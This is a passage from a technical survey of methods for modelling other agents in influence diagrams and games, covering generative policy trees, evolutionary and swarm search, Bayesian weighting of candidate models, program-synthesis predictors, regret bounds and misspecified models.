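There are three obvious repairs. The first is to reject incomplete outputs and try again, which may be what step 5 intends. With the 18-step record this could take a very long time, because the network has only seen "empty" at this node. The second is to choose the real action with the largest output. But training has pushed the outputs for all three real actions towards zero at this node, so which one is largest is nearly arbitrary. The third is to leave empty nodes out of the loss, so that training doesn't push the network towards "empty". In this example, training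 would then have no effect on the outputs at that node, and the action would depend on the network's random starting values.

The second and third repairs can work if other training trees have an action at the missing node. Suppose the training data also contain complete cautious and hasty trees. The incomplete cautious tree differs from the complete one in 2 of its 28 entries and from the hasty one in 8. Its code will probably lie close to the complete cautious tree's, so the decoder will tend to put "open left" in the gap. This relies on the same assumption as clustering and the compatibility test, that trees which look alike in the recorded part are alike in the rest. Unlike those methods, the network learns which similarities matter and can draw on many trees at once. It adds no information about what this particular agent does after two growls from the right.

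With a single record, only trees with a different first action can supply the missing part. In the earlier record of 33 pieces, the trees that begin with opening a door could borrow only from those that begin with listening. But an agent that has just opened a door, causing the tiger to move, is in a different situation from one that has been tracking the tiger, even if both then hear the same growls. Training on records of several agents would give the network more relevant trees to borrow from.

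Step 4 also removes some of the variety that the method is supposed to create. If the decoder gives 0.6 to "listen" and 0.4 to "open left", the new tree always uses "listen". A random code changes the action only if it gives another action the highest output. Sampling each action from the decoder's output probabilities would keep both possibilities, much as multiple imputation does.

### A score that seems to run backwards

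Pan and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the best K trees. One is the sub-tree measure of diversity. The other is a new score that they call the information confusion degree, which uses the decoder's confidence in the actions it chose. If p is the decoder's probability for the chosen action at a node, the score of a set is

−Σ ln(1 + h) · p ln p,

summed over all nodes of all trees in the set. The weight ln(1 + h) is the same as in the loss.

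They explain that a node is unreliable when the margin between the likeliest action and the others is small, and that the aim is "minimal information confusion". But they also write that they want the score to be as high as possible, and the selection formula maximises it. These instructions conflict, because −p ln p is zero when p = 1 and rises as p falls to about 0.37. A tree whose every action is certain therefore gets the lowest possible score, 0. For a three-step tree in the tiger problem, the score is 0.31 if the decoder gives 95% to each chosen action and 2.20 if it gives 50%. Taken literally, the method keeps the trees that the network is least sure of.

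The printed score probably has one minus sign too many. Other formulas in the paper also contain errors. The Kullback–Leibler term has its sign reversed, so minimising the loss as printed would push the codes ever further from the standard normal. The formula for the weights spreads the first action's weight over seven of the 28 entries instead of four. The experiments presumably ran on code without these errors. The score could still make some sense as printed. A network is often unsure where the training trees disagree, so a set of uncertain trees might cover more possibilities.

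Correcting the sign would leave two problems. The decoder's confidence reflects how well the training trees agree with each other, and trees from one short record may all agree and all be wrong. The score also sums over trees and ignores overlap between them, so ten confident trees that differ only in one late action could fill the model node, whereas the sub-tree measure adds little for repeated paths.

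### Breeding trees instead

The main rival in the 2024 experiments generates candidates with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. Pan, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Modelling Unknown Behaviours of Other Agents*, apply it to influence diagrams. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Ev-IDID*, present a demonstration program that evolves several populations of trees. The basic method is as follows:

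1. Write each known tree as a string of digits, one for the action at each node.
2. Give each tree a fitness, which is the reward the modelled agent would expect from following it.
3. Choose the fittest trees as parents. Make new trees by swapping stretches of the string between two parents (crossover) and by changing a few digits at random (mutation).
4. Keep the fittest of the old and new trees, and repeat until the average fitness stops improving.
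5. Turn the best K strings back into trees.

If 0 means "listen", 1 means "open left" and 2 means "open right", the cautious tree is 0002001 and the hasty tree is 0210000. Exchanging the second and third digits between the two trees produces the children 0212001 and 0000000. The first child opens a door at the second step, as the hasty agent does, and opens a door again at the third step if it has heard the same side twice. The second child only listens.

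If each agent's reward depends only on its own door, the cautious tree earns 2.7 on average over three steps, constant listening earns −3 and the hasty tree earns −8.5. Because fitness depends on these rewards, the algorithm will soon drop the hasty tree, even if it came from a real agent that the subject agent has watched many times. A network trained on that agent's record would tend to keep the hasty behaviour.

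Like the 2022 method, the genetic algorithm needs the modelled agent's rewards, whereas the autoencoder needs only the record. But mutation can produce actions never recorded at a given node, and the rewards give a basis for preferring some of them. In the running example, the fitness score would correctly favour "open left" after two growls from the right, while the autoencoder gives no comparable basis for choosing it.

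### Seven methods on two problems

Pan and colleagues compared seven ways of filling the model node in the tiger problem and the drone chase, at T=3 and T=4. They used the same planner to solve the diagram in every case.

| Method | Source of the candidates | How they were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Six known models | All six |
| Earlier diversity method | New trees generated from known ones | Sub-tree diversity |
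| Genetic algorithm | Trees bred from known ones | Expected reward |
| Autoencoder, random choice | Trees from the network | At random |
| Autoencoder, diversity | Trees from the network | Sub-tree diversity |
| Autoencoder, confusion score | Trees from the network | Confusion score |
| Autoencoder, unweighted loss | Trees from a network trained without the row weights | Confusion score |

All methods except the plain one had ten candidates. For each test, Pan and colleagues picked the modelled agent's true behaviour at random from the model node, let the two agents interact 50 times and averaged the subject agent's rewards. They report the rewards only in graphs.

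In the tiger problem, four methods beat the plain one: the earlier diversity method, the genetic algorithm, and the autoencoder with either the diversity measure or the confusion score. The confusion score did about as well as the earlier diversity method, and Pan and colleagues suggest that the problem is too simple to show a difference between them. The weighted loss beat the unweighted one. Pan and colleagues don't list random choice from the network's trees among the methods that beat the plain one, so generating trees with the network was probably not enough without a good way to select from them.

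In the drone chase, the autoencoder with the confusion score did best overall. The genetic algorithm and the unweighted autoencoder also did well at T=3 but fell behind it at T=4. Pan and colleagues credit its advantage to the confusion score and the weighted loss, which matters more in longer plans.

Pan and colleagues also compared the two ways of selecting trees. In the tiger problem, sets chosen by the confusion score were almost as diverse as sets chosen for diversity. In the drone chase, the sets chosen by the confusion score were less diverse when K was large, but the subject agent's reward tracked the confusion score more closely than it tracked diversity. They conclude that the network's trees are already so varied that measuring diversity no longer helps to find the true one. They add that generating more trees doesn't guarantee greater diversity or a better chance of including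 the true behaviour.

The running times, in seconds, are for generating ten trees:

| Method | Tiger, T=3 | Tiger, T=4 | Drones, T=3 | Drones, T=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.26 | 32.41 | 8.16 | 406.57 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.8 | 45.1 | 27 | 637.18 |
| Earlier diversity method | 442.94 | 573.85 | 81.96 | 97.40 |
| Autoencoder, confusion score | 2.09 | 5.36 | 9.23 | 41.84 |

The autoencoder was faster than the genetic algorithm in every case, and about fifteen times faster in the largest. At T=4 it was also faster than the plain method, probably because it doesn't have to solve a decision problem for the other agent. Two planning horizons are too few to support Pan and colleagues' claim that its running time grows linearly with the horizon. From T=3 to T=4, the running time grew by a factor of 2.6 in the tiger problem and 4.5 in the drone chase, while the input grew by factors of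 2.1 and 4.0. The input's length increases exponentially with the horizon.

### How much the experiments show

The method aims to generate a set of candidates that is likely to contain the modelled agent's true behaviour. The experiments don't measure this likelihood, because the true behaviour came from the model node. In 2022, Pan and colleagues themselves criticised most work on these diagrams for assuming that the node contains the true behaviour. The rewards from 2024 show how well the subject agent plays with different sets of candidates when that assumption holds.

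The experiments also don't test how the method handles gaps. None of the seven methods discards incomplete trees, fills them with random actions or uses the compatibility test from 2021. The paper doesn't give the length of the record or the number of training trees, which together determine how many gaps there were. If the record was long, there may have been hardly any. A more direct test would cut the record of a known tree to various lengths and count how often each method recovers the missing actions.

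The small number of interactions is another weakness. With only 50 rounds, as in the 2022 experiments, a small gap between two methods may be due to chance. Both problems are also small, with at most 85 nodes in a tree.

Within these limits, the results support the narrower claim that a network can produce candidate trees quickly without information about the other agent's rewards, and that a subject agent that plans with a selection of these trees does about as well as one that uses slower methods, or better.

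### Swarms and newer networks

The same group has since generated trees with two other methods, both modelled on animal groups (Pan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Improved decisions for unknown behaviours in interactive dynamic influence diagrams*). In particle swarm optimisation, which imitates flocks of birds, each tree is a "particle" that can change in every round. At each node where it differs from the best tree of the round or the best tree so far, it may switch to that tree's action. In ant colony optimisation, simulated ants build trees by choosing an action at each node. Actions that bring a high expected reward collect more "pheromone", which attracts later ants and partly evaporates after each round.

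They started with eight known trees, ran up to 200 rounds and kept the best twelve trees. They compared the swarm methods with the genetic algorithm and with a planner that used only hand-made models. In one series of tests, the modelled agent followed one of four behaviours outside the candidate set. All three search methods beat the hand-made models, and the particle swarm usually did best. This is a fairer test than the one in 2024. However, the four behaviours were optimal policies for some model of the modelled agent, and a search for high rewards is suited to finding such policies.

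The particle swarm also did best in larger problems. With three other agents in an 11-by-11 drone chase, the chaser's average reward was 34.1 with the particle swarm, 25.9 with the ant colony and 19.1 with the genetic algorithm. For the ordinary drone chase at T=4, with the true behaviour outside the set, Pan and colleagues write that the genetic algorithm did better than the ant colony, but the statistical test in their table shows a significant advantage for the ant colony.

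The 2025 tests did not include the autoencoder, so its rank among these methods is unknown. It appears to be much faster than the particle swarm, which took 604 seconds on the drone chase at T=4, while the autoencoder took 42 seconds on the 2024 version. But this comparison is unreliable. The 2025 timings for the genetic algorithm and the hand-made models match the 2024 ones to the hundredth of a second, although the 2025 paper describes a drone chase with nine possible observations instead of four. With nine observations, a four-step tree would have 820 nodes instead of 85.

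Pan and colleagues also give a bound on the prediction error of the swarm methods:

Pr(total error ≤ φ) ≥ 1 − |A|T · e^(−2TNφ²/(r|A|²)).

The total error is T times the largest error at any step, |A| is the number of actions, N is the number of rounds and r is a random number between 0 and 1. With three actions, three steps and 200 rounds, the bound gives more than 99.99% confidence in a total error of at most 0.3. No term in the bound counts observations of the modelled agent, so it implies that the subject agent could predict a stranger almost perfectly by running the search for long enough. The proof treats the trees that the search produces as a random sample of the modelled agent's behaviour, but they are trees that would earn a high reward, and a careless or unusual agent may behave quite differently.

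Pan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Methods for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, return to the problem of limited records. They compare several kinds of generative neural network and propose an adversarial autoencoder. Autoencoders of this type usually replace the Kullback–Leibler term with a third network. This network learns to tell the encoder's codes from random draws, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Their autoencoder uses the Wasserstein divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. They report that it improved the subject agent's results in two standard test problems.

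Candidates don't have to be trees at all. In *PopGen* (2026), they are short computer programs, which take about eight seconds each to generate.

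## Weighing the candidates as the other agent acts

Equal weights made the subject agent hedge too much in some of the earlier examples. Once the modelled agent starts to act, the subject agent can do better by moving weight towards the candidates that predicted its actions. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. For a candidate m and a history H,

P(m | H) = P(m) · P(H | m) / Σ P(m′) · P(H | m′).

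P(m) is the candidate's starting probability, or prior. P(H | m) is the probability that the candidate would have taken all the recorded actions, given what it had observed before each one. The subject agent computes it by multiplying the probabilities the candidate gives to each recorded action. The denominator adds up P(H | m′)P(m′) over every candidate m′, so that the new weights, the posterior, sum to 1.

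If the candidates are deterministic policy trees, one action that a tree did not predict rules it out permanently, even if the modelled agent made a mistake. The usual remedy is to give unpredicted actions a small probability. With three actions, for example, a tree's predicted action might get probability 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05.

Suppose the subject agent in the tiger problem assigns probability one third to each of three candidates: the cautious tree, the hasty tree, and an impulsive tree that opens a door at every step. It learns that the modelled agent listened, heard a growl from the left and listened again.

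| Candidate | Start | After the first "listen" | Product for both actions | After the second "listen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 33.3% | 48.6% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 94.5% |
| Hasty | 33.3% | 48.6% | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 5.2% |
| Impulsive | 33.3% | 2.7% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.3% |

The first action did not change the odds between the cautious and hasty trees, because both predicted it. The second multiplied the odds in favour of the tree that predicted it by 0.9/0.05 = 18. Every action that only one tree predicts has this effect, so the total change in the odds depends only on how many more correct predictions one tree has made than the other. If the cautious agent slips once and acts as only the hasty tree predicts, its next action that only the cautious tree predicts cancels the effect on the odds.

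How fast the weights shift depends on the assumed rate of slips. With a probability of 0.6 for the predicted action and 0.2 for each of the others, the same two actions give the cautious tree a weight of only 69%. The rule also treats slips as independent, so it will shift the weights too fast when a tired player makes several in a row.

The subject agent can still update its odds if it hears only the creaks. Silence follows a step without an opened door 90% of the time and an opened door 5% of the time. After allowing for slips, silence at the second step multiplies the odds by about 9 instead of 18.

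### The favourite or the whole posterior

The simplest way to use the posterior is to play a best response to the candidate with the most weight. This works once one candidate has 94% of the weight, but it can fail earlier. Suppose the cautious tree has 28%, and three trees that open some door at the second step have 24% each. The subject agent has heard two growls from the left and is at its last step. The best response to the cautious tree is to open the right door, with an expected reward of 6.7 if that tree is correct. Averaged over all four candidates, opening that door loses 2.8, while listening loses 1. The difference arises because the three other trees, though they differ in details, all imply that the tiger has moved.

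Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2016), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, study an agent that plans against the whole posterior. For each of its own actions a, it computes

E(a | H) = Σ P(m | H) Σ P(b | H, m) · Q(a, b | H),

where the first sum runs over the candidates and the second over the modelled agent's possible actions b. Q is the immediate reward plus the value of the subject agent's best next action, worked out the same way from the longer history. The weights inside that next step are the ones the subject agent would hold after seeing b, so the calculation includes the benefit of learning something.

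In the king-or-jack game, a call that loses money on average can still be worthwhile if the subject agent is now allowed to see its winnings after each call. Suppose it gives 80% probability to the honest bettor, whose big bets mean a king, and 20% to the bluffer, whose big bets mean a jack. If we ignore small bets and count a fold as zero, calling a $10 bet loses $6 on average, so the subject agent should fold when only one hand is left. If four more big bets will follow, a single call reveals which player it faces. It can then fold to the honest bettor or win $10 from the bluffer on each of the four later bets, which adds $8 on average. Calling is now worth $2 on average, but a planner that looks only one hand ahead would fold every time and never learn which player it faces.

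The drawback is that the number of imagined futures, and with it the computation, grows exponentially with the depth of planning. In practice, the subject agent therefore plans only a few steps ahead or samples some of the futures.

Southey and colleagues proposed three ways to use a posterior over an opponent's strategies in poker: play a best response to the whole posterior, to the single most probable strategy, or to a strategy drawn at random according to the weights. Ganzfried and colleagues report that responding to the whole posterior did significantly better than the other two in a simplified game. Their program for three-player Kuhn poker follows an equilibrium strategy for a fixed number of hands while it updates the weights, and then starts responding to the posterior. The delay keeps it from acting on weights produced by a few lucky cards. The program won significantly more than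 every other agent in their tests, including agents that played an exact equilibrium.

### Do the weights find the truth?

Albrecht and colleagues carried over a theorem from game theory to settle when updating works. Suppose the modelled agent keeps one fixed behaviour, that behaviour is in the candidate set, and every candidate starts with a positive weight. The subject agent's forecasts of future play then come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities. (A later section takes up the case in which no candidate is true.)

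An agent can forecast another agent's actions well without being certain which candidate model is right. In one example, the other player cooperates as long as the subject agent cooperated in the previous round. After a defection, it switches to defecting forever with probability 0.1 if it is one type and 0.5 if it is the other. A subject agent that always cooperates predicts this player perfectly but never learns its type. If the subject agent defects and sees the player switch to permanent defection, its belief in the 0.5 type rises from 50% to 83%. Later rounds add no evidence, because both types now defect every time, and the subject agent has lost the other player's cooperation.

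The rule fails if the modelled agent switches between behaviours. Suppose one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and a coin toss picks the type afresh each round. Once both actions have come up, each candidate has a likelihood of zero and the posterior is undefined. Allowing for slips avoids the division by zero, but with two actions and a 10% slip rate, the posterior puts almost 99% on the A type once A has been played two more times than B, when the probability that the next round's type is A is still one half.

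To handle switching, Albrecht and colleagues add up the probabilities that a candidate gave to the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This learns the coin toss correctly but can fail on an agent that never switches. If the agent always plays A, and the candidates are "always A" and "A or B at random", the sums grow by 1 and 0.5 a round, so the weights settle at 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying would converge on "always A". Adding is guaranteed to learn the correct weights only if the candidates, in the long run, stop overlapping and stop randomising.

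With several modelled agents, neither version detects that one of them always does the opposite of another, because both keep separate weights for each agent. Putting weights on combinations of types fixes this, but with ten types for each of four agents there are 10,000 combinations.

### How much the starting probabilities matter

Each action that separates the two trees changes their odds by a factor of 18, so a bad prior soon stops mattering if the encounter is long enough. If the cautious tree is true but starts at 5%, against 95% for the hasty one, one such action raises it to 49% and a second to 94%. A three-step encounter in the tiger problem may contain only one such action, so this prior could still leave the two trees about equally likely at the end.

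Albrecht and colleagues tested whether the prior still matters after many rounds. They used 78 two-player games with two actions per player, and compared ten automatic ways of setting starting probabilities over ten candidate types, which always included the true type. The agent using these priors often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and usually within twenty. Yet the choice of prior significantly changed its average payoff in many games, even over 10,000 rounds.

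This happened because the other player was learning too. A different prior led the subject agent to open differently, which shaped the other player's view of it, and the two could settle into a different pattern of play that a short-sighted planner did not escape. Planning further ahead helped if the subject agent could see far enough to steer back to a better pattern. A moderate increase in planning depth sometimes made the prior matter more, because differences between types that lay beyond the old horizon now affected the first move.

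The choice of prior had a real but modest effect on payoffs. In three published examples, the average payoffs under the ten priors differed by at most 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Some priors were consistently useful. One, an optimistic prior, weights each type by the tenth power of what the subject agent could earn from it in five rounds, so a type worth 18 points starts with about six times the weight of a type worth 15. It tended to raise the subject agent's payoff. A prior built from the other player's earnings tended to raise the other player's payoff and the total.

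### Sampling small automata

Updating weights one by one requires a list of candidates short enough to go through. In *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs*, Panella and Gmytrasiewicz do not list their candidates, which are finite controllers, machines with a few nodes. Each node holds probabilities for the other agent's actions, and each possible observation leads from that node to one fixed next node.

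Three-step trees misrepresented the patient agent that tallies growls, but a controller with five nodes represents it for play of any length. The nodes stand for a tied tally, a lead of one for each side, and a lead of two for each side.

Even with a single action fixed at each node, there are 3^5 × 5^10, or about 2.4 billion, ways to fill in a five-node controller for the tiger problem, and Panella and Gmytrasiewicz set no upper limit on the number of nodes. Their prior is a "stick-breaking" distribution, which is like breaking a random fraction off a stick for the first node, a random fraction of the remainder for the second, and so on forever. Most of the stick goes to the first few nodes, so small controllers start out more probable, but larger ones can become more probable if the other agent's record supports them.

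A Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm approximates the posterior by taking a random walk through the possible controllers, spending more time around those with a high posterior probability. The subject agent plans against an ensemble of controllers collected during the walk. When the subject agent could observe the other agent perfectly, the learned controllers came to behave like the true one as the record grew. With partial observation, the subject agent still received more reward by using the learned controllers, even against an agent that had no controller and computed its policy as it acted. More complex behaviour produced larger controllers.

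The method needs no information about the other agent's rewards. But it assumes that the subject agent knows what the other agent can sense, because the subject agent has to guess which observations moved the controller from node to node.

### Short programs as candidates

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, start from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. A predictor can use the script without working out where the pedestrian is going or why. Their method, ROTE, proceeds as follows:

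1. Give a language model the record of observations and actions, if necessary after turning it into a description in words.
2. Have the model write 30 short Python programs, each of which takes an observation, may keep an internal state, and returns one action.
3. Set each program's starting probability to the probability that the language model gave to its text.
4. Multiply by the likelihood of the record. A program's predicted action gets 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally, which is the noise model of the tiger example above.
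5. Replace programs that predict almost nothing correctly, up to twice.
6. Run the most probable programs on the current observation and predict the action with the most weight behind it.

They tested it in two environments. Construction is a small grid with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent has six actions. The agents' behaviour came from ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner. Partnr is a household robot simulator, where language-model agents do chores with 19 high-level tools and see only part of the house.

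ROTE was compared with three other methods. Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to copy recorded actions. AutoToM has a language model propose beliefs and goals for the agent, then works out which action would follow from them. The third method asks a language model for the next action. The table gives the best result for each method across three small language models, alongside the score for blind guessing.

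| Test | ROTE | AutoToM | Asking the model directly | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in Construction, next ten actions | 52% | 20% | 34% | 17% |
| People in Construction, next ten actions | 33% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Language-model agents in Partnr, next action | 54% | 5% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE also beat behaviour cloning significantly in all three tests. Its programs could be reused on a new grid without relearning, and although their accuracy fell, it was still higher than that of every other method. Once the programs exist, predicting further steps takes almost no computation, whereas the two competing methods that rely on a language model have to query it again each time.

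In the human study, ten people acted out their own interpretation of each script for 30 steps. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a run and predicted the next five actions. ROTE predicted the players' actions about as well as these people overall, but did better on repetitive scripts such as moving in an L-shape, and worse on the clockwise patrol and on goals such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Unlike ROTE, the people had seen three earlier runs by the same player. For the scripted agents, Jha and colleagues found no significant difference between ROTE and people, but with 25 predictors, the study could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction.

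The verbal description in step 1 made little difference in Construction, although one published description presents a patrolling agent as exploring at random. In Partnr, the description lowered accuracy from 54% to 16%, probably because it left out details that the programs needed.

#### Why short programs?

A program can fit any 20-step record perfectly by listing the moves (move right at step 1, right at step 2, up at step 3, and so on), but the list gives no basis for predicting step 21. A short program has no room for such a list, so if it fits all 20 steps, it has probably captured a regularity. Jha and colleagues appeal to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which gives shorter programs higher starting probabilities. In that theory, the total expected error of the forecasts stays below a limit set by the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

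The cautious agent's missing action is a good test of this preference. At least three rules fit all 18 recorded steps. The first opens the other door if both growls came from the same side, and otherwise listens. The second opens the right door after two growls from the left and listens in every other case. The third is the same as the second, except that it also opens the right door after two growls from the right. Only the first treats the two sides alike, and in a language with a word for "the other door" it doesn't need to mention left or right. A preference for brevity would therefore tend to predict the missing action correctly, unless the agent favoured one door.

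ROTE asks the language model for concise code, and step 3 penalises length further. If each token (a word or piece of a word) in a program has a probability of 0.9 on average, 100 extra tokens divide the starting probability by about 38,000. With six actions and ε at 0.1, each action that one program gets right and another gets wrong changes the odds by a factor of 45, so the longer program needs three more correct predictions than the shorter one to overtake it. In the experiments, accuracy was higher in settings where programs were shorter on average. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that brevity was the cause.

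Keeping only the most probable program predicted as well as averaging ten or thirty, which seems to go against planning with the whole posterior. But the odds move so fast that after 20 steps, one program, or several that make the same predictions, will usually have nearly all the weight. The measure also favours the single program, since it only counts whether the likeliest action was right. Jha and colleagues did not have a subject agent act on the forecasts. If they had, the remaining doubt would have mattered where a mistake could be serious, such as opening the tiger's door.

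*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) applies a related idea to ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. A language model edits a correct solution program until it reproduces the answer somebody gave, including any mistakes. For grids of ten or more cells, the program's output may differ from that answer in up to two cells, which is a cruder way of allowing for slips.

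### What a larger set costs

Extra candidates take starting weight away from the good ones. The cost of this has a simple limit if one scores a forecast by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that occurred. With N candidates at equal weight, the mixture's probability for the whole record is the average of the candidates' probabilities. That average is at least 1/N times the probability from the best candidate. Taking negative logarithms gives

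loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the best candidate + ln N,

however long the record. Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm*, credit the result to Vladimir Vovk. In the example with three candidates, the cautious tree's loss over two actions is 0.21 and the mixture's is 1.25. The difference, 1.04, is just inside ln 3 = 1.10.

With unequal weights, the limit on extra log loss relative to a candidate that starts at weight w is −ln w instead of ln N, so a starting weight of 5% gives a limit of 3.0. Solomonoff gives shorter programs larger starting weights, which makes the limit lowest for the simplest behaviours.

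The extra log loss from starting with more candidates grows only logarithmically. It is at most 3.4 for thirty candidates, 7.7 for all 2,187 three-step trees of the tiger problem, and 33.8 for the 4.8 × 10^14 trees of the drone chase. These limits are still large for a short record, since guessing blindly among three actions for three steps gives a total loss of only 3.3. A subject agent that starts with all 2,187 trees at equal weight does no better than blind guessing on its first pass through the tree, because at every node the remaining trees are split equally among the three actions.

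Wu and colleagues extend the limit to families with infinitely many behaviours. If every behaviour's predicted probabilities are within α of some candidate's, a slightly smoothed mixture loses at most 2αT + ln N more than the best behaviour in the family over T predictions. Suppose an agent listens with some fixed unknown probability and otherwise opens a door. With N evenly spaced candidates, every possible probability is within 1/(2N) of a candidate, so the limit is T/N + ln N. This is lowest when N equals T, which suggests using about 20 candidates after 20 observed actions. The calculation only minimises an upper limit for a very simple agent, but it gives a rough idea of how few candidates a short history can support.

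Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, drop the assumption that any candidate is true. Their "experts" are weather forecasters who each give a chance of rain every morning, and the weather may be anything at all, even hostile. A forecaster's loss is the chance of being wrong when betting at the stated odds. They give an algorithm whose total loss over ℓ days exceeds that of the best of N experts by at most

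√(ℓ · ln(N + 1) / 2) + log₂(N + 1) / 2.

| Predictions | Extra mistakes with 10 experts | Extra mistakes with 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.7 | 23.6 |
| 10,000 | 111 | 191 |

A hundredfold increase in candidates less than doubles the extra loss. Even with ten candidates, however, the subject agent can make 13 extra mistakes over 100 predictions, when tossing a coin would give about 50 in total. The extra loss is far lower if the best candidate is nearly perfect. If that candidate never errs, and the subject agent knows this in advance, the limit on extra mistakes with 1,000 candidates drops to about 5.

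### Choosing among prepared poker strategies

These limits apply when the subject agent can check every candidate against every action. The problem is harder if the candidates are its own responses, because it sees only what it won with the response it played. *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) solved a version of this problem for two-player limit Texas hold 'em, which has about 3 × 10^14 distinct situations. Almost none of them come up in a match of 3,000 hands, so the researchers did not try to learn the opponent's strategy during play. They prepared a set of responses beforehand and estimated only how much each would win.

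The preparation used the logs of 13 programs from a 2010 poker competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each. For every program, it produced a response that exploits the program's habits while limiting the loss if the opponent is different, and a "mimic" that imitates the program. It then built a smaller set by repeatedly adding the response that most increased the winnings against all the mimics, assuming that an oracle picked the best response in the set for each mimic. This selects for usefulness to the subject agent, much as value equivalence does.

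During play, the algorithm weights each response by an exponential function of its estimated total winnings, so the better ones quickly get most of the weight, but every response keeps at least 2%. The agent plays the weighted mixture. After each hand, the algorithm estimates what every other response would have won, by considering other cards the agent might have held and earlier points where it might have folded. These estimates are unbiased only if the mixture sometimes takes every action that any of the responses would take, which is one reason for the 2% minimum.

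Bard and colleagues compared a set of four responses with the full set of 13. The figures are thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) won per hand:

| Opponents | Fixed equilibrium strategy | 4 responses | 13 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mimics that the small set targets | 369 | 733 | 660 |
| All 13 mimics | 174 | 293 | 290 |

Against the four mimics, the larger set won 10% less than the smaller one, even though it contained all the same responses. The best single response, used throughout, won 606. Bard and colleagues attribute the gap between the sets to exploring more options. Based on the logarithm alone, the effect would be small, but the 2% minimum adds a loss that grows in direct proportion to the size of the set. Even after finding the best response, the agent with 13 must put 24% of its weight on the others, compared with 6% for the agent with four.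 Against all 13 mimics, the two sets did equally well, although the smaller one had no response made for nine of them.

The last test used the 2011 competition, with each of the two agents replacing Bard and colleagues' original entry, which had finished third with 224. The agent with four responses would have won with 317 to the runner-up's 277. The agent with 13 would also have come first, with 290 to 275, though that margin was not statistically significant. Neither agent had a response prepared for any of the 2011 opponents.

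## When the true behaviour is not among the candidates

Outside experiments, the true behaviour is usually missing from the candidate set. This misspecification often does little harm, as in the 2011 poker competition, but updating can leave the modelling agent almost certain of a false model.

### Certain and wrong

Suppose the modelled agent cooperates at random half the time. The subject agent gives equal weights to two candidates, one that cooperates 20% of the time and one that cooperates 70% of the time. Every cooperation multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% candidate by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and every refusal multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so one of each multiplies them by about 1.31. After 50 observations, half of each kind, the odds are about 900 to 1 in favour of the 70% candidate.

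The forecast has got worse. With equal weights, the subject agent expected cooperation 45% of the time, which was nearly right, but now it expects 70%.

Few records of 50 steps contain exactly 25 cooperations, and replacing one refusal with a cooperation changes the odds between the two candidates by a factor of 9.3. The favoured candidate therefore varies from record to record, but the subject agent is usually confident. In about three records out of four, one of the two false candidates ends up with more than 98% of the weight. This is usually the 70% candidate, but in one out of ten of all records it is the other.

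The Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy, explains where the weight goes. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives the formula for two outcomes. If the true probability is p and a candidate predicts q, the divergence is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence from the true probability, 50%, is 0.223 for the 20% candidate and 0.087 for the 70% candidate. The difference, 0.136, is the average amount that each observation adds to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the 70% candidate. Fifty observations add about 6.8, which corresponds to odds of about 900 to 1. In the long run, the weight moves to the candidate with the smallest divergence, however large that divergence is. Confidence in that candidate grows faster if its rival is worse. If the 20% candidate predicted 5% instead, the same 50 observations would favour the 70% candidate by about 10^16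 to 1, although that candidate would be no closer to the truth.

A fixed mixture of the two candidates, with 60% of the weight on the 70% candidate, would predict exactly 50%. Nguyen and colleagues estimate such mixtures by assuming that the modelled agent picks a candidate afresh for each play. Their method calculates the probability that each candidate produced each recorded play, averages these probabilities over the plays to get new weights, and repeats. In the example, the weight on the 70% candidate rises from 50% to 52.5% in the first round and then climbs towards 60%. Against opponents that mixed several library strategies, ordinary updating still lost 7–15% as much as assuming random play. The mixture method lost less than 1% once it had one observed play for each of the opponent's situations.

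No mixture of these two candidates can reproduce an agent that cooperates 90% of the time. In such cases, using a library of candidates can be worse than assuming random play. When Nguyen and colleagues had a learner update during 4,680 hands of Leduc poker, the library methods lost at least 1.6 times as much as a baseline that assumed random play. A method that reconstructed the opponent's strategy without a library lost about half as much as the baseline.

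The closest candidate also depends on the subject agent's actions, because they determine which predictions it can check. Suppose it can ask for help or threaten, and every candidate assumes that if the other agent cooperates with probability θ when asked, it cooperates with probability 1 − θ when threatened. In fact, the other agent cooperates 90% of the time when asked and 60% when threatened. A subject agent that always threatens sees 60% cooperation, settles on θ = 0.4 and concludes that asking would work only 40% of the time. It keeps threatening, and all the forecasts it can check are correct. If it had started by asking, it would have settled on θ = 0.9 and kept asking.

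Economists call this kind of stable error a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) defines it as a state in which players best respond to their beliefs and assign probability only to the models closest to the truth, given the feedback that their play produces. The players never consider that all their models may be wrong.

### When the nearest candidate is good enough

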